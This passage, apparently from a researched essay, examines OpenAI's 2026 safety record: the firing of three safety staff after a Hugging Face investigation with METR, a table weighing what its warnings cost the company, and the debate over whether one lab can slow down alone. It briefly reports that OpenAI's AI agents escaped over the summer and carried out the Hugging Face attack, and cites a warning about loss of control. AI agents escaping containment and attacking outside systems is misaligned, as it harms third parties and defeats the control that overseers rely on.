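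Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", so Korbak could have followed the usual practice and still broken a rule. Wang acknowledges opening a message she wasn't meant to read. But a breach of policy doesn't explain why OpenAI dismissed three people at once instead of warning them, and the company hasn't made its reason public. Although employers often have legal reasons for silence in such cases, the remaining staff still have to guess which conversations with outside evaluators could get them fired, which is what the three say they fear most.

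Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. According to the letter, Altman publicly promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have continuing access like that of employees. If OpenAI keeps that promise in its treatment of METR, the dismissals will look more like an ordinary, if harsh, personnel decision, but the researchers' account will become much more plausible if it narrows the evaluators' access.

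### What the warnings have cost OpenAI

A warning is better evidence of sincerity if the person giving it pays for it. By this measure OpenAI's record is uneven.

| Statement or act | Cost to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Altman's warnings of January to May 2023 | Little; they also brought him influence |
| Months of testing before the GPT-4 release | Delayed income from a finished model |
| Request for licensing, May 2023 | None, because Congress didn't create a licensing agency |
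| Computing power for Superalignment | Far less than the company had promised |
| Inviting METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack | Embarrassing findings and more questions from the Senate |
| Training pauses of 2026 | "Great cost and delays", in the company's words |
| Call for limits on superintelligence, November 2026 | None so far |

Some of these steps also benefited OpenAI. Testing GPT-4 made it a better product, and after the summer's escapes OpenAI had to secure its systems for its own sake. Still, a desire for publicity doesn't easily explain the steps, because OpenAI could have kept the delays shorter and the investigators out. It is also hard to explain why OpenAI didn't keep its computing pledge if alignment really came first.

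### The pace he helps to set

The argument over Altman's September post began before he published it. Axios reported that in the preceding week, AI executives and researchers were urging governments and rivals to impose the restraint they felt unable to exercise alone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic over what he saw as a race with OpenAI, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, arguing that China wouldn't join one and that "nothing else matters" if it pulls ahead.

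Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had warned that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". But when Axios asked about a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public, he acknowledged that OpenAI didn't have one and called this "the big issue". The company said it was working on such safeguards. It could adopt a reporting policy without waiting for China, Congress or its competitors.

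Landymore made the same complaint more sarcastically about the November post, which Altman published on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. He compared the news that Altman found progress too fast to a headline in the satirical newspaper The Onion, and wrote, "If only there was someone who could do something about it."

The usual reply is that one lab slowing down alone would change little. Suppose OpenAI leads its nearest rival by two months. If OpenAI stopped for six months, the world's most capable AI would arrive only two months later than it otherwise would have, and the rival would then be in front. If the rival were less careful, the result could be worse. This is why Altman asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment to human control as OpenAI.

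The reply is sound about the industry's overall speed, but a company can still take smaller steps alone. Hours before Altman's post, for example, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to the start of training for its next model, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it. The reply also does not apply to accidents inside a lab. OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack by waiting until it could contain its agents, whatever its rivals did.
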